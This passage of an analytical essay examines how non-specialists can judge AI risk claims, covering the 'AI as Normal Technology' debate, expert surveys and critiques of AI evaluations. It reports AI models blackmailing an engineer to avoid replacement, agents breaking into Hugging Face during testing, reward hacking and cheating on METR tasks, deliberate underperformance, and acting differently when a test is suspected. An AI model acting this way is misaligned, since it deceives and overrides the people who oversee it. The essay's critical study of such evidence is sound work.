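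Vaughan's account is harder to check. It would fit if staff had seen earlier, harmless escapes and got used to them. The gap between April and the end of July at Anthropic is consistent with that, but it is equally consistent with nobody having noticed, which would be a monitoring failure and need a different remedy. Vaughan could tell the two apart at NASA because an official inquiry had left a huge archive of internal documents. A newcomer on a legislative committee could similarly ask the AI companies what earlier escapes their staff recorded and how they classified them.

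A reader of Perrow's and Vaughan's books might well have predicted in June 2026 that some AI company would have a serious accident while testing. But both books start from disasters and work backwards. They don't list comparable organisations that avoided disaster, so a reader can't use them to estimate how often such organisations have one.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

The best-known argument from the history of technology for staying calm about AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. For Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the fundamental question about AI is whether they are right.

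They mainly argue that invention, product development and adoption move at different speeds. A laboratory can improve its methods quickly, but someone then has to turn them into products, and people have to reorganise their work around those products. Their chief example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, factories had electric motors but got little extra output from them. The gains came when owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line and retrained their workers.

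Where mistakes can do serious harm, caution slows adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a sepsis-detection tool that did well in its developer's tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

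The essay also uses this history to assess the risks of AI. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by cutting back on safety, until regulation stopped them. For accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, because a country that runs unsafe reactors mostly harms itself and so has little reason to race. They think a catastrophically misaligned system is unlikely to make it through the ordinary process of adoption, because if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put its successor in charge of something important.

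The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. It argues that the essay focuses on the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones set the pace. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The adopters who matter most to the argument are AI companies, which face little regulation, know how to use their product, and can use it to build the next one. If this speeds up AI development enough, slow adoption in other industries won't matter much.

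I don't think the comparison with electricity can settle this, because electric motors did not design better electric motors. The two sides mainly disagree about whether AI can contribute substantially to designing better AI, which is a technical question.

The AI Futures Project also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor setting aside catastrophic misalignment as "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero. It cites the economist Tyler Cowen's description of the Covid debate in early March 2020. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections, while "base-raters" trusted that very bad outcomes are rare, and the base-raters were wrong. Covid is only one example, and the reply also mentions a false alarm, the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. People also understood how infections multiply, whereas they dispute how a capable AI could lead to a catastrophe. The comparison still suggests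 that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is a poor reason to act as if it were safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust numerical estimates of AI risk because, as they write in a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, there is "no useful reference class" for it. That position is reasonable, but it also creates a problem for them, because if no past case can show that a catastrophe is likely, the history of electricity can't show that it is unlikely either.

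The accidents of July 2026 also exposed a gap in the argument about paperclips. The argument relies on people finding bad behaviour before they deploy a system widely, and the essay predicts that risks will come mainly from deployment, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing. The break-in does give some support to the essay's recommendation that potential victims should hold the main defences, since Hugging Face was the first to disclose it.

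### Slow adoption and fast progress

By late 2026 there was some evidence on both halves of the dispute. Census Bureau figures cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) put the share of US firms using AI at about 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. That four-point gain in eight months is respectable, and about what someone who had studied the spread of electricity would expect. The figures may overstate how much firms rely on AI, since they count a firm that uses it once a week the same as one that has rebuilt itself around it. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about individuals, noting that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but that it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

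The capability of the best models changed very differently. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules, and humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 99.9% with added software OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory, but that score isn't directly comparable with the other two.

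These two measurements don't contradict each other, and a puzzle score is weak evidence of whether a model can run a payroll department. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against inferring one from the other, and had said that methods could improve suddenly. But anyone who used the pace of electrification to predict how fast AI itself would improve would have been badly wrong.

For that question about capability, earlier AI tests were a better reference class than earlier machines. Narayanan and Kapoor compare progress in AI to climbing a mountain with false summits, because each time researchers beat a test, they discover its limits and build a harder one. They meant this as a warning against reading too much into test scores, but it also suggests that models that score almost nothing on a new test may not score so low for long. A newcomer probably wouldn't think of this reference class, though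 people who follow the field would think of it at once.

### Sorting by the wrong features

An experiment by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), reported in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, suggests why. They gave 24 textbook problems to eight advanced physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course. They asked each student to sort the problems, without pencil and paper, into groups based on how they would solve them.

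The undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike. All eight put two problems about rotating discs together, and seven put two about blocks on slopes together. The doctoral students grouped problems that needed the same law of physics, such as the conservation of energy, even when one involved a spring and another a slope. The two groups shared only five of the 20 categories used in the study. In a follow-up, Chi and colleagues wrote problems whose appearance suggested different groupings from the laws needed to solve them. One novice labelled two of them "conservation of energy" because they were worded in terms of energy, although solving them required the conservation of momentum.

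The undergraduates made about as many groups as the doctoral students, and nearly the same groups again when they re-sorted the cards. Their system was orderly and stable, and they could not have seen from it that it was the wrong one. They were also faster, taking 30 seconds per problem compared with the doctoral students' 45.

The 1981 study had only sixteen participants and probably overstated the contrast between novices and experts. In *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, Mason and Singh (2016) gave a similar exercise to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each. Skill varied widely, and many first-year students in the calculus-based course sorted the problems as well as graduate students did. The problems and instructions weren't identical to those used in 1981, but the result is encouraging for newcomers because it suggests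 some people learn to look past a problem's surface features after a fairly short course.

Grouping by similarity is harder for AI than for mechanics. Physics students can check their groups against laws that every physicist accepts, but there are no such laws for checking what AI most resembles. The relevant features also depend on the question. The speed of adoption depends on how much work people have to reorganise, and in that respect AI does look like electricity. For capability, it matters more whether developers can make progress by adding computing power. A newcomer will therefore do better with a separate reference class for each of the five links than with one for AI as a whole.

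Choosing which past events to compare an AI incident with can depend on details that only a specialist would know to look for. The Hugging Face break-in could be grouped with cybercrime, the obvious choice, because someone got into a company's computers without permission. It could also be grouped with leaks from disease laboratories, because an organisation lost control of something it was testing. That comparison draws attention to containment and to how quickly staff notice an escape. But METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, which burglars and viruses don't do. A model that has learned from being scored might, but a person has to know something about how developers train models before that seems like the right feature to classify the incident by.

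## Checking evidence without being able to repeat the research

Hardly anyone who reads about a test of an AI model could run the test again. The same goes for drug trials and climate records, and people with no laboratory have still learned to read those critically, mostly by asking how the researchers got their result. Five questions carry over to AI:

1. Compared with what? If a model lies in 10% of trials, the instructions may have caused it, and only trials without those instructions can show whether they did.
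2. Measured how? Researchers have to turn "deception" or "coding ability" into a count of something, and the counting rule can decide the result.
3. Selected by whom? Somebody chose which trials, examples and models to report.
4. Paid for by whom? AI developers run many of the tests on their own models, and outside testers depend on them for access.
5. Repeated by anyone? Replication Index, a blog on research credibility, cites a 2026 study by Tyner and colleagues in which only about half of originally significant claims held up when researchers tested them again.

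People can ask all five questions without knowing any machine learning. Psychologists have tested whether people can use this kind of skill outside the field where they learned it.

### Whether the skill carries over

*The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) describes experiments in which people were taught the law of large numbers, the rule that a larger random sample tends to be closer to the population it came from. The participants then worked on everyday problems. In one, a traveller plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better.

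In the first experiment, 347 adults and high school students from suburban New Jersey answered 15 of these problems. The group with the most training had spent about 25 minutes reading about the rule, watching an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn and studying three worked examples. They reasoned statistically in 64% of their answers, compared with 42% for people with no training, and 71% of their statistical answers were good, compared with 54%. The worked examples all concerned things anyone can measure, but the training helped just as much with subjective matters, such as choosing a college.

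Everybody in that experiment took the test straight after the lesson. In a later one, Fong and colleagues telephoned 193 men on a university statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last, and said they were surveying opinions about sport. They asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. The statistical answer is that a player has to have an exceptionally good year to win, and his next year will probably be closer to normal. At the start of term 16% of the students gave an answer of this kind, and at the end 37% did, so most still missed the point after a whole course. On two other questions the course made no difference, and the researchers could not explain why.

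People mostly went wrong by not noticing that statistics applied. In the first experiment, they used statistical reasoning on 75% of the problems with an obvious element of chance, such as a lottery, but on only 33% of the subjective ones. When they did use it, they did so about equally well on both. A list of questions ought to help people notice, but someone who has only memorised the five above may be no better off. One group got only a one-sentence statement of the rule, a short example and a hint that it might be useful, and did no better than people who got nothing. The people who improved had read a proper explanation or seen the rule applied to cases.

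Technical training does not reliably teach people to evaluate evidence. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, compared graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. Training in medicine and psychology greatly improved students' reasoning about statistics and research methods, but training in chemistry did not. A doctor who has never written code may therefore be quite well prepared to read a report on an AI test.

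Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers tested how well people without a psychology PhD can judge published research in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020). They gave 233 people short descriptions of 27 well-known findings. Other scientists had already repeated all 27 studies and got the same result for 14 of them. Participants guessed which ones correctly 59% of the time, while answering yes every time would have scored 52%. Participants who also saw how strong the original evidence was, with a label such as "moderate evidence", scored 67%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*.

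The participants' predictions were more useful when they agreed. In a summary on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, the researchers report that nine of the ten findings people trusted most had replicated, while none of the four they trusted least had. Opinion on the other thirteen was split, and five of those replicated. These counts include predictions from people who were shown how strong the evidence was, so people relying on hunches alone may do somewhat worse.

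One reason to doubt that newcomers would do as well with AI research is that the laypeople who beat chance in this kind of work read short, plain descriptions written by experts, as *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) points out. People who had to read the papers themselves might do worse. A newcomer to AI usually depends on a summary too, and often the company that built the model wrote it.

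The second reason is that the findings were about people, whom the participants had been watching all their lives. Nobody has that kind of experience with neural networks. For example, training a model to write insecure computer code can make it behave badly on subjects that have nothing to do with code. Most newcomers would probably doubt that result, but *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) singles out the experiment for its careful testing. A newcomer should therefore trust the five questions more than a feeling that a result sounds unlikely.

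### The blackmail study

In May 2025, Anthropic reported in a document accompanying its model Claude Opus 4 that the model would sometimes try to blackmail people. Testers gave the model access to emails at an invented company. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new one, and that the engineer in charge of this was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. The programmer Simon Willison quotes this passage from the document.

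A month later Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs. TechTalks wrote in *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) that "faced with an existential threat, the AI chose to act against its operators." A newcomer could easily conclude that AI systems fight back when people try to switch them off, and that the assistant on an office computer might do the same.

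When Anthropic's testers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, no model blackmailed anyone. This comparison shows that the models were not blackmailing people at random. To support the headline, the study would also need a comparison with an ordinary office, where an assistant has other ways to pursue its goal. Summerfield and colleagues point out that, according to the study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

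The 96% figure is a share of runs of one invented scenario. To estimate the risk to real users from it, a reader would need to know how often an assistant learns the secrets of an executive who is about to replace it, and how it behaves when it has more choices. Anthropic wrote that it had not seen this kind of behaviour in real deployments.

Both the researchers and the journalists were selective. The researchers wrote a scenario that would bring the behaviour out, and the journalists then picked blackmail from a study that also covered corporate espionage.

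Anthropic paid for the research and tested its own product alongside its competitors'. A company would not normally advertise that its product blackmails people, but one that presents itself as unusually careful about safety may gain from doing so. Since Anthropic could have had a motive either to play down the finding or to exaggerate it, knowing who funded the research doesn't help much in judging it.

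The results from 16 models make it unlikely that the blackmail was a quirk of one company's training. But one team ran all the tests, using scenarios it had written itself. The evidence would be stronger if a second team found the same behaviour using its own scenario.

The study did show that leading models in 2025 would sometimes blackmail a person without being told to, when little else would serve their goal. Even a rare behaviour matters in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Newcomers who dismiss the study because its scenario was contrived also make a mistake. Crash tests are contrived too, but they show what happens in a crash, though not how often cars crash. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar distinction between capability (what a system can do) and propensity (what it tends to do).

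### What the ape-language research got wrong

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute think the blackmail study is part of a wider pattern. They reviewed research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend, and compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

The attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language began very well. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He had hoped Nim would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees, but he found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated request for an orange. A duller explanation fitted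 better: Nim made signs more or less at random until the treat arrived. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published.

Summerfield and colleagues see four of the same faults in work on scheming. Researchers rely on anecdotes, they often have no hypothesis or control group, they have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and they describe the results in exaggerated terms. Three of their examples need no technical knowledge:

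- OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind. Later accounts often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had done the browsing for the model.
- In a study of models that cheat at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, and an unexpected move may just be a bad one.
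- Researchers have given a model a task and also told it to shut down, then reported that it sometimes resisted. Summerfield and colleagues suggest running the same test with desserts. Tell a model to recommend one dessert and mention that another is better. If it wavers between them, nobody will worry about human extinction.

The last example shows a good habit for newcomers, which is to replace a frightening story with a dull one of the same structure and see how much of the worry is left.

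Summerfield and colleagues also anticipate objections. One is that apes did not get cleverer, whereas AI models improve every few months. They grant this, and admit that a study that waits for every possible control could come too late to be useful. Another is that a single anecdote is enough when the worst case is terrible. They answer that one bad line call doesn't show whether a tennis player is cheating or made a mistake, so researchers have to find out whether the behaviour recurs.

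Their answer is weaker on the objection that people should act on poor evidence because so much is at stake. They reply that the stakes should not affect how anyone assesses the evidence. That is correct, but an official who believes there is only a 5% chance that a model schemes can still want precautions, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. The paper's criticisms are a reason to lower that probability, but they don't show how low it must be before precautions stop being worthwhile.

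Events have also weakened the complaint about fictional scenarios. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of a real company, Hugging Face. "Scheming" may still be the wrong word. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, and Summerfield and colleagues had already compared Nim's frantic signing to "reward hacking", which means getting the reward without doing the task. A system can do that without a secret plan and still cause a lot of damage.

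### One model, several scores

Questions about measurement are often the easiest for a newcomer to use, because testers tend to publish their scoring rules. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. The suite had over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR gives its results as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this does not measure how long the model can keep running.

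Sol cheated, by breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. What METR did with those runs decided the score:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

According to R&D World, the confidence interval without the cheating runs ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because METR had lost much of its data on the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

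A newcomer could catch the main problem by asking how METR scored the runs, since the scoring rule changes the result by about a factor of 24. They could also notice from the tasks that the longest take a person about a day, so a horizon of nearly seven working weeks is a projection far beyond the tasks tested.

The right scoring rule depends on what the reader wants to know. An employer who needs working software should count cheating as failure. The choice is harder for someone worried about what Sol could do if it tried, because a model that cheats on a long task might have been able to finish it honestly, and the run doesn't show whether it could. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure may therefore make Sol look less capable than it is.

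It also helps to ask who controls the report. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The approved post still includes the unflattering news about cheating, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had anything removed.

GPT-6 Astra got two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model remembers. The ARC Prize Foundation got 62.7% with its standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning it has almost no room left to improve.

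Both scores are genuine. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with a competitor's model, since otherwise the comparison is partly between harnesses. But people who use AI models for real work or misuse them also add software to them, so 99.9% may be the more relevant score for judging what a determined user could get out of Astra.

### Flaws that only insiders found

In these two cases the testers published more than one score, so readers could see the flaws just by looking at the scores. Some flaws, though, can be found only by someone with technical skill.

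SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that companies used for years to show how well their models write code. A program runs tests on each answer and marks it right or wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A newcomer who asks how OpenAI selected the problems will see that this percentage applies only to the audited problems, not to the whole set. At least 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, which is still a high rate of about one in six.

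But a newcomer could not have found the faulty tests, because finding them requires reading the code and recognising a correct solution that the test rejects. Asking whether anyone had checked the problems would not have been enough in 2024 either. OpenAI released the set that year after software developers had reviewed the problems to remove unfair ones, hence the "Verified" in its name. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, so there is now a second opinion from outside OpenAI.

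The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model can score well on such a problem by repeating a memorized answer, like a student who got the exam paper in advance. The score alone doesn't show whether this happened, so someone has to search the training data, which companies rarely publish, or test whether the model can reproduce solutions it should never have been trained on.

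A low score may understate a model's ability, because scores depend on the instructions, tools and number of attempts that the testers give the model. The gap between Astra's two scores shows how large this effect can be. If the ARC Prize Foundation had published only the 62.7% score, readers couldn't have told from it that the same model could solve nearly every task with different software around it. A newcomer can ask how hard the testers tried and whether anyone else got better results from the same model, but judging the answers takes experience with such tools.

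A model may also do worse on a test when a high score carries a penalty. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of a set of mathematics questions right. It then scored lower, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Summerfield and colleagues warn that some such results may show only that models follow instructions. Either way, someone reading the score would underestimate what the model can do.

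Finally, some models can recognise a test. When researchers showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation, the models did better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object that this doesn't show a model can tell when it is being tested itself. A program can distinguish indoor photographs from outdoor ones without being able to tell whether its own computer is indoors.

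Anthropic's blackmail study sorted Claude Opus 4's runs by what the model had written in its reasoning. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it had written that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it had written that this was a test. Nobody assigned the model to one belief or the other, so something else may explain part of the gap. Still, a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer in the laboratory than it is. These figures therefore suggest that the study may understate the risk, though a sensible newcomer who has noticed how artificial the scenario is will probably conclude that the study exaggerates the danger.

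A newcomer can't run any of these checks, but an official or a journalist can ask the testers whether anyone has. Has anyone who can read the questions checked them recently? Has anyone looked for them in the training data? Did a second team try to get a higher score? Did the testers read the model's reasoning for signs that it had noticed the test? If any answer is no, the score is less certain than it looks, but the newcomer still can't tell whether it is too high or too low. SWE-bench Verified had both faulty tests, which lower a score, and remembered answers, which raise it.

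## Deciding which experts to believe

A layperson who can't check an AI test has to rely on people who can, and those people disagree about AI risk. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the "novice/2-expert problem" and asked whether a layperson can have good reason to trust one of two rival experts more than the other without becoming an expert.

He compared the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out which witness was really there and which has poor eyesight. Goldman looked for similar evidence about experts and came up with five sources:

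1. the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what other experts think of their competence, as shown by degrees, posts and prizes
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

### Arguments and credentials

Experts make many claims that a layperson has no way to verify, which Goldman calls "esoteric". A layperson can still follow a debate between experts. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first knows more.

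A newcomer who can't tell which expert is right can still notice when one of them repeats a claim instead of answering an objection to it. Suppose a sceptic says that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. A worried expert replies with "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals call for some of the same intermediate steps. Staying switched on is one of them, because a system that is off can't achieve anything. The sceptic can answer that this applies only to systems with lasting goals of their own, and that nobody has shown that training produces such systems. The worried expert now has to address that objection rather than explain instrumental convergence again.

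This method favours people who have had the argument before. Someone who has debated AI risk for ten years has a reply to most objections, while an engineer hearing the argument for the first time may struggle to answer and still be right. Goldman himself warns that quick, polished replies are poor signs of knowledge. Written exchanges are fairer because both sides have time to think, so the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is a better place to start than a televised debate.

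Credentials are even less help with the best-known disagreement, between Hinton and LeCun, who shared a prize for the same line of work. The prize is good evidence that both understand how neural networks learn, but it doesn't show which of them is right about AI risk.

### Who is an expert on AI risk?

Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. In the weak sense, an expert only has to know the evidence and the leading researchers' views on it, and may be wrong about the main question. Nobody can yet show who is right about AI risk, so a newcomer can at best identify experts in the weak sense.

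Many machine learning researchers may not be even weak experts on AI risk. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two thirds were academics and about ten were AI safety researchers. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

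Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but his table shows that 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.) Not knowing a specialised term is fairly normal, though. About 41% were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning.

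The respondents who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. For example, Field asked respondents how well they knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some researchers are sceptical because they haven't encountered the arguments for AI risk. If so, a newcomer should give their scepticism less weight. But it could also be that people who are already worried seek out the literature. People who can explain what a rising sign is are more likely than average to believe in astrology, but that correlation isn't evidence for astrology.

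Field's data give some reasons to be careful with the first reading, though they can't settle which is correct. He had respondents read a short passage, chosen at random from four, and found no significant effect on their opinions, but five minutes of reading is a weak test of what a year of study would do. The link between knowledge and concern is also weaker than his conclusion suggests. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Much of that correlation may come from the safety researchers, who were far more worried than the others and knew the terms better. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that paid for the survey, and people who are already worried are more likely to apply to such a programme.

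People who worry about AI risk do seek out the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before anyone had spoken, the median attendee put the probability of human extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%.

Both readings are probably partly true. A newcomer can get around this problem by asking a researcher who isn't worried what is wrong with the argument from instrumental convergence. A researcher with a good answer has considered the danger and rejected it. One who has never heard of the argument may still be right, but hasn't given the newcomer a reason to dismiss it. The newcomer should also ask worried experts how developers train models, because Field found that the most concerned respondents knew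 slightly less about machine learning than the others.

### What the larger surveys show

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Katja Grace, who was already worried about AI in 2017, leads the surveys. The group ran the latest one in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 responses.

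AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. A commenter on his post replies that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy. This is reasonable, but it wouldn't persuade the researchers whose answer was close to zero.

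The wording of a question can change the answers a lot. AI Impacts asked the researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers gave a 50% chance by 2042. It also asked when every occupation could be automated, and the date for a 50% chance was 2098. The two questions sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are 56 years apart. If researchers' answers on their own subject depend this much on phrasing, the 10% for extinction only roughly indicates how worried they are.

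It is also hard to know who chose to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may contain too many optimists about AI's potential, although one might expect worried people to answer more often. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 round, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

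Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That is consistent with the AI Impacts survey, because a person can believe in a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about deepfakes. The AI Impacts answers also predate the accidents of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers about AI that can improve itself. About 30% found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

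These surveys do refute the claim that only outsiders and cranks worry about AI risk. They give much weaker support to any particular number.

### Why counting heads misleads

The figure of 10% recurs in estimates of existential risk from AI. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance within a decade above 10%, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The AI Impacts median was 10%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the same figure from asking 241 language models from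 33 developers the AI Impacts question.

These estimates have sources in common, though a newcomer could easily take them as four separate confirmations. Researchers have heard Hinton's warnings, and language models learn from text full of what Hinton and other researchers have said. The estimates also answer different questions, since Hinton and Hubinger were talking about the next ten years and the survey set no deadline.

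Goldman uses probability to show why shared sources matter. Suppose an expert has an 80% chance of believing a claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Learning that she believes it multiplies the odds that it is true by 80/20, or 4, which takes a listener from 50% to 80%. A second, equally reliable expert who agrees independently multiplies the odds by 4 again, which brings the probability to about 94%. But if the second expert is a follower who agrees with the first 90% of the time, whether she is right or wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds by 90/90, or 1. The listener should stay at 80%, no matter how many such followers agree.

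Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle does not always hold. For example, if the followers chose their leader carefully from several candidates, the number of followers is some evidence that the leader is good. But that helps only if the followers could judge the candidates, and the newcomer's original problem was how to judge experts.

Most experts are neither independent nor mere followers. A standard formula from statistics covers the cases in between. Suppose *n* experts each estimate a quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ. The variance of their average is

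σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

If *m* experts were completely independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, *m* is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more experts barely helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. If the 241 language models had a correlation of 0.9, they would count as about 1.1 opinions.

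Nobody knows how correlated experts' errors about AI risk are, because measuring those errors would require knowing the right answer. Correlation also makes agreement among sceptics count for less, since they went to the same universities as each other and read each other's posts. A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence on either side.

Group exercises can make the problem worse. In a Delphi study, experts answer a set of questions, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Losses of over $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic. The method helps people correct careless mistakes, but some of the final agreement may come from participants moving towards the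 group's answers.

It is more useful to ask how each expert reached their view. A computer security specialist who has studied how agents escape from sandboxes and an economist who has studied races between companies have different evidence, so if both are worried, the second's opinion adds evidence to the first's. Goldman also gives some weight to the agreement of an expert who started from a colleague's argument, looked hard for a flaw and couldn't find one.

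### Who gains from warning, and who from reassuring

Financial interests can have a large effect on what experts conclude. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

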